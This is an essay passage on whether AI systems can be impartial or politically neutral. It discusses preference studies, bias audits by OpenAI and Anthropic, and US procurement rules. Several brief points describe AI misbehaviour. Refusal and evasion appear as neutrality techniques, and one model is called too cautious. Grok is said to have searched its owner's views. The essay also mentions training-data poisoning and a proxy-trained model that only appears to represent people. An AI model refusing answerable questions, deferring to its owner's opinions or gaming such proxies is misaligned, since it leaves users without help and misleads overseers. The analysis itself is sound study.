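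Earlier studies that gave models questionnaires designed for people found that the answers changed with the language of the prompt or the order of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated and rephrased their questions to check for this, and the preferences remained stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all, and collected over 1.2 million decisions.

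For 50 outcomes, the models ranked different kinds of outcome in broadly the same order from task to task, but their exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1, which would still be a serious bias, but it could reverse a rate of 2 to 1. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the particular figures for that model.

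They also repeated part of a study by Kerche and colleagues, who had concluded that GPT-4o-mini consistently favours richer countries when it answers questions such as which country has the better "vibes". On subjective questions like that, the models from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen series and Anthropic leaned toward poorer countries in the new tests. All five models moved toward poorer countries when writing a video script and toward richer ones when they had no task, which is the condition in which earlier audits had tested them.

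These studies are good evidence that models make systematic choices nobody specified, but poor evidence that each model places a fixed value on a Japanese or an American life. Unstable values may be worse for the town than biased ones. A machine that weighs newcomers differently when it drafts a press release than when it drafts a budget isn't applying one rule, so residents would have no consistent rule to object to.

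Mazeika and colleagues also tried to correct a model's values. They trained it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly and report that its political biases shrank, even in situations that were not in its training. But they drew the assembly's profiles from the United States census, so nobody in Japan or Pakistan was represented. Such an assembly might be a fair way to settle American policy, but it is not a fair way to decide how much a Pakistani life is worth.

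### The best case for even application

Defenders of applying one rule to everyone can accept all of this and still prefer fixed rules to case-by-case judgement because fixed rules are predictable. If the library publishes its formula, a student can find out that two late returns this year will lead to a deposit and act accordingly. She can also tell whether the library has made an exception for someone else. A librarian who decides each case at the desk may be kinder, but borrowers can't predict her decisions and may never find out that she waives the deposit for her friends.

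A rule is also easier to audit than a doctor's decisions, which no one can rerun with one motive removed. Obermeyer and colleagues could show exactly how the health program went wrong because they had its inputs, scores and target. They could then change the target and run the program again on the same patients.

Their results also give some reason to doubt that human discretion would correct a bad rule. Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enroll, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference too small to separate from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9 per cent, so changing the target would have made far more difference than the doctors' judgement did.

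This is a strong argument for using explicit rules, but it depends on outsiders being able to see and test them. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as unusual, because companies normally keep such programs secret. LaCroix uses the economic idea of non-verifiability, where people can see what an agent did but can't prove it to a court or regulator. Residents judged by a secret formula are in a similar position, since they may suspect it is unfair but can't show it. A language model doesn't have a formula that anyone could publish.

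The same consistency spreads mistakes. A prejudiced doctor harms her own patients, while a program with the wrong target can put the sickest people at a disadvantage in every hospital that uses it. Whether applying one rule to everyone is better or worse than leaving decisions to individual discretion depends on how soon someone finds the mistake and whether the program's owner fixes it.

### What would show that a target is an impartial standard

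No calculation can establish by itself that a target is an impartial standard, but several tests can find one that fails.

The simplest test is to compare the target with other reasonable ones, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If all the reasonable targets help much the same people, the choice between them isn't a significant source of partiality. The town's budget fails this test badly, since switching the measure from visits to hours moves all the money from the sports ground to the library. Neither measure is necessarily wrong, but whoever chooses one should explain that choice to the side that loses the money.

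The council should also check the target against evidence produced in a different way. In the health study, blood tests showed that patients with equal scores were not equally ill. The test results did not depend on how much anyone had spent on care, so they could expose an error in the spending records. The library could have someone who doesn't know the borrowers' ages review the return dates of books.

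Impartiality also depends on who chose the target, and whether they would have chosen it if they had been on the losing side. A council dominated by footballers may sincerely believe that visits are the best measure of a good town. But if they switched to hours as soon as someone showed them (falsely) that counting visits would close the sports ground, that would suggest bias. An even better test would be to ask them to commit to a measure before they know which building it favours, for the same reason that people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance.

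The hardest requirement is a reason that the people who lose could accept. A sick patient who missed out on a nurse would not be satisfied to hear that the system predicted cost because the data were easy to get, especially once she learned that the same records contained a better target. A punctual student might accept paying a deposit because other people are waiting for the books, if the deposit is small and the library returns it promptly. The council can explain its reasons to the people who lose, tell them what they would gain or lose under each alternative, and see how many accept. Their answers will not be conclusive, because some people refuse any rule that costs them money, and others, like families who have never had a library, may have learned to expect too little.

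## Whether neutrality on contested questions can be measured

The council can ask both sides whether the machine has described their dispute fairly, instead of asking people to accept a loss. Suppose a resident asks the town's machine whether the library deserves more money than the sports ground. If library users and sports players would both call the answer fair, the machine has helped people with opposed goals without taking a side. The council could measure this impartiality if it had a workable definition of a fair answer.

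### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025) offers a definition in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, after rejecting two simpler ideas. The first is that a machine should never change anybody's political opinions. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people talked about politics with several language models. The conversations shifted voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train that effect away, but the model might then hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts were likely to change a user's mind. The second idea is that a machine should be objective. Stray replies that a writer can mislead people using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include.

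His own definition builds on Wikipedia's policy of a "neutral point of view", under which the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. He calls it maximum equal approval. Researchers show people on each side an answer and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. They don't ask whether people agree with it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that is also equal across the sides. Suppose the town's machine has written three answers:

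| Answer | Readers who approve | Players who approve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | Rejected, because approval is unequal |
| B | 60% | 60% | Chosen |
| C | 55% | 55% | Rejected, because B does better with both sides |

A and B please the same number of people if there are as many readers as players, but A pleases more if readers are the majority. Equal approval therefore protects the smaller side, which simply counting the people pleased would not do.

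Taken literally, the rule would prefer B to an answer that 80 per cent of readers and 65 per cent of players approved, even though both sides like that answer better. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which suggests a different rule of choosing the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less. This rule also picks B from the table, but it wouldn't reject an answer that both sides prefer just to make their approval more equal.

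People can manipulate either version. Players could cut their side's approval of B from 60 to 30 per cent by pretending to find it unfair. The gentler rule would then favour an answer slanted toward sport, which 40 per cent of readers and 80 per cent of players approve of. Even honest people may be hard to satisfy, because of what Stray calls the "hostile media effect", in which people on both sides of a heated dispute see even careful, balanced reporting as biased. He suggests that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20 per cent approval from each side.

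Surveys are also too slow for a machine that answers thousands of questions a day, and with 100 people on each side, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, too wide to distinguish B from C. Stray therefore proposes training a model to predict what each side would approve, like the reward models in RLHF. The prediction would be a proxy, with the usual risk that a system trained to score well on it learns to make people feel represented without representing them.

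### Who the sides are, and what happens when one is wrong

Stray bases his case on the equal dignity of the people who hold opinions, not on the opinions being equally good. But his measure gives equal weight to groups, so somebody has to decide which groups count. He would identify groups from data, such as clusters of people who vote alike on Pol.is, and include positions that many people hold or that affect many people. He thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups at a time. He warns that someone could make a position look more popular than it is by planting material in a model's training data.

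In the town, the obvious sides are readers and players. A third group may want lower taxes and less money for both buildings, and the villagers want access to the ground. If the machine surveys only readers and players, it may find an answer that both groups approve but that leaves out the villagers. Stray calls choosing the groups perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal, and Gert said no impartial method could make that choice.

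One side may also be mistaken about the facts. Suppose many players believe that nobody uses the library. An answer that reports the visitor count gets 70 per cent approval from readers and 45 per cent from players, while one that omits it gets 60 per cent from each. Both versions of the rule select the answer without the count.

Stray expects this to be uncommon, because people who value accuracy will not approve an answer that leaves out important evidence. They can also approve an answer that states their view fairly and then gives evidence against it. This reply is good for people who hold their beliefs loosely, but weak where a false belief is the main support for one side's position. Stray says that a machine needn't hedge about the shape of the earth for most users, but that it should give a flat-earther the best arguments for a flat earth, in the hope that those for a round earth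 will prove more convincing.

A safer version would first discard any answer that contradicts or omits well-established, relevant facts, and then compare approval only among the rest. Someone would have to decide which facts are established, but this is usually easier than deciding what a good town is, since readers and players can count the library's visitors together.

### The case that neutrality is impossible

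Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. They give four theoretical reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also political views.
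- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can verify neutrality. The consequences of an action are uncertain, and an outsider can't be sure of the intentions behind it.

The town's budget illustrates the middle two. Committed readers and committed players both oppose a 50–50 split. A machine that does nothing, as Yudkowsky's would when wishes conflict, favours whichever side did better last year. Fisher and colleagues add technical reasons: training data and human raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

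They still describe eight ways developers can approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The table applies these to the resident's question about which building deserves more money.

| Technique | What the town's machine would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The resident learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Give last year's figures without judging them | A bare figure can look like an endorsement |
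| Reasonable pluralism | Set out the case for each building | Somebody decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Take a side and label the answer as slanted | People may be swayed despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | Answer alike whoever asks | The common answer may itself be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | Adopt the leaning of the person asking | People hear only what they already think |
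| System transparency | Publish a description of its own leanings | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leave residents to choose among machines with different leanings | Some views may have no machine |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none does well on all five. Several of the techniques also conflict, since a machine can't both treat every user alike and adopt each user's leaning.

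Fisher and colleagues' argument succeeds against a machine that claims to be neutral in every respect. It is much weaker against a claim of neutrality in a stated respect, such as giving readers and players equally good help with their letters to the council. That claim can be true even if the machine favours letters over riots. Fisher and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. Their last reason is the weakest, because an auditor can test for impartiality in Gert's sense without knowing anyone's intentions.

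Stray also accepts that AI systems can't and shouldn't be free of values, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Maximum equal approval is a way to choose among the answers that reasonable pluralism would allow. It also provides a number that shows which of two balanced answers is closer to neutral, which Fisher and colleagues' list does not.

### Whether "neutral" means the view of the dominant group

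The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made an older and more radical objection in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). To be impartial, she argued, a person would have to set aside her own situation, feelings and loyalties, and nobody can do this. People who believe they have done it tend to mistake their own group's experience for everyone's. Members of powerful groups are seldom corrected, so their outlook passes for the general view, while other people's views sound like special pleading. Young thought the ideal of impartiality also helps to justify rule by officials, since consulting people seems unnecessary if impartial officials are already deciding for them.

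Most residents, for example, see the library's steps as just part of the building and a ramp as an extra for a special group. A machine trained on what most residents write might describe the ramp as "additional spending on accessibility" and never describe the steps as a decision to keep some people out. No sentence in its answer would be false or rude, and most readers and players would call it balanced.

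Defenders of impartiality can reply that Young's complaint depends on the ideal she attacks. If it is wrong to present one group's outlook as everyone's, that is because everyone's outlook deserves consideration. Her argument then shows that people often fail to be impartial, and that they should check their judgements with those who see things differently. Maximum equal approval includes such a check, because it involves asking each group instead of trusting an expert to imagine the answers.

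This reply works only for groups that the survey includes. Wheelchair users may be too few to appear as a cluster in voting data, and they may not have a position on the library's budget. Young wanted disadvantaged groups to have their own representation in public decisions, and in some cases a veto over policies that directly affect them. Stray concedes part of her point, writing that treating two sides symmetrically can be unjust if one has much more power. But his measure has no term for power, so the council would have to add disadvantaged groups deliberately.

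### The developers' rules and tests

The companies that build language models have adopted working definitions of neutrality although this dispute is unresolved. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI summarises the relevant principle of its *Model Spec* as keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid "unsolicited political opinions", to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic keeps reticence as Claude's default and compares this to the reticence of professionals who deal with the public.

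These are defaults, and businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, so the sports club's assistant may argue for the sports ground. Some of the training also goes beyond balance. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained models on traits that include not pushing people to change their minds, which is close to the rule against persuasion that Stray rejected.

Each company published a test of its models in the autumn of 2025:

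| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics from two opposing sides |
| What counts against a model | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing opinions as its own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Giving one side better help; refusals and missing counter-arguments scored separately |
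| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| Models tested | Four from OpenAI | Six from five companies |

OpenAI scored answers for bias from 0 (none) to 1. Among its older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and the company reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote didn't score zero. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and more on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal questions producing more bias than charged conservative ones.

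OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, nearly one in a hundred of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI used its own definitions and developed the test mainly for English-language use in the United States.

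To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic, such as to write persuasive essays for Democratic and Republican health policies, and compares the responses. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the result.

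Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. The models still disagreed on 8 per cent, so the test is stronger evidence that Llama 4 lagged behind the rest than of how the leaders rank. Agreement between the models doesn't prove them right, since they may share a bias. They also applied the instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that Claude seemed to put more emphasis than GPT-5 on whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation.

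More recently, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. This is an improvement for a resident who wants a balanced briefing, but it may not be for one who asked for a campaign speech.

Neither company asked people on each side whether the answers represented them fairly, which is what Stray's definition requires. The closest outside evidence is an earlier study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, which Harrison (2025) described for Stanford's business school in May of that year. Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics, and many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance that more users trusted. Because the study came before both companies' tests, it can't confirm or refute their results.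 It shows that opposed groups can agree about which way an answer leans, so people's approval of an answer doesn't depend only on their party. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, and outsiders could put the same answers to human judges from both parties.

### A government that requires neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs US federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

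The order supports this with examples, including an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and of the American founders. Those images were inaccurate, and people of any party could object to them. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, and treats them as ideology. Many researchers regard them as descriptions of how institutions work. A truthful model asked about the American health program would have to report that it disadvantaged Black patients. The parties disagree over whether the model may call this systemic racism, so a rule that settles the question favours one party's view.

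The order fails a simple test of neutrality, which is to swap the sides. If the town required its machine to be neutral and avoid "dogmas such as the importance of reading", no reader would call the rule neutral. In its own *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning. In FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models*, Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center objected instead that the order held suppliers to "an impossible standard".

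Supporters can answer that a buyer is entitled to specify what it buys, and that the order requires less than its title suggests. It forbids developers only from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, and exempts judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. It also lets suppliers comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. Much of this is what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency, not neutrality.

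Vought's (2025) guidance under the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, moved further from the original wording by dropping the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. This White House budget office memo, dated 11 December, required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user resources and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. It sets no pass mark, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves.

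The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then tried to write a standard clause. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reported that the agency's March draft barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of a revised draft. The version issued on 28 September drops the ban. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,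 a civil liberties group, told FedScoop for *‘Hallelujah’* that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant, and that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that its guidance of 20 October describes compliance with both principles as mandatory and supplies contract templates. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a disputed output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Lyskawa (2026) warned in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly.

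According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the GSA clause was in force for new solicitations by mid-November 2026, though the formal rulemaking remained separate. Two parts of the same government were therefore buying language models under different wordings of neutrality. Neither wording includes a test that a contractor could use to determine in advance which answers will pass.

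### Which questions count as contested

Every test of balance starts from a list of questions on which a model ought to be balanced. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from prominent cultural issues. A test built on such a list can't detect a bias that both parties share. If readers and players agree that the villagers should pay double, a test built from the town's disputes won't include a question about whether the machine treats villagers fairly.

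Fisher and colleagues' own experiment shows how much depends on the list. They asked models about statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that the right response was a direct answer. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its responses and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. By the researchers' standard, Claude was too cautious. Someone who considers human rights a contested Western idea would say that Claude was the more neutral of the two. (GPT-4o also did the labelling, and people who checked a sample reached only 75 per cent agreement.)

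No survey can remove this choice, but the council could make it openly. It might publish the list of topics on which its machine must present several views, let residents and villagers propose additions, and give a reason for each one it refuses. This would be another public procedure for setting principles, with the same difficulties over who takes part.

### Answers and actions

The companies' tests grade a model's written replies to prompts. Anthropic's test covers one reply at a time, and OpenAI's excludes web search, where a model chooses which sources a user will see. Neither test varies the opinions of the model's owner to see whether the replies change, a check that became necessary after Grok searched for Elon Musk's views.

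The gap grows when the machine acts, because a budget has to divide the money, while an answer can present both cases. Readers and players might both say that the machine described their views perfectly and still disagree about its decision. Maximum equal approval can therefore test the machine's explanation of a budget but not the budget itself. To judge the budget, the town needs terms that both sides have accepted.

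To test other kinds of action, an auditor could adapt Anthropic's method to pairs of tasks. One copy of the machine would organise a campaign for the library and another would organise one for the sports ground, with the same time and money. The auditor would compare how many residents each copy contacted, how good its leaflets were and how many problems it solved without being asked. If the library campaign made 200 useful contacts and the sports ground campaign made 40, and the gap persisted when the auditor repeated the test with equally popular causes, the machine would be favouring one side, even if it could describe both fairly.
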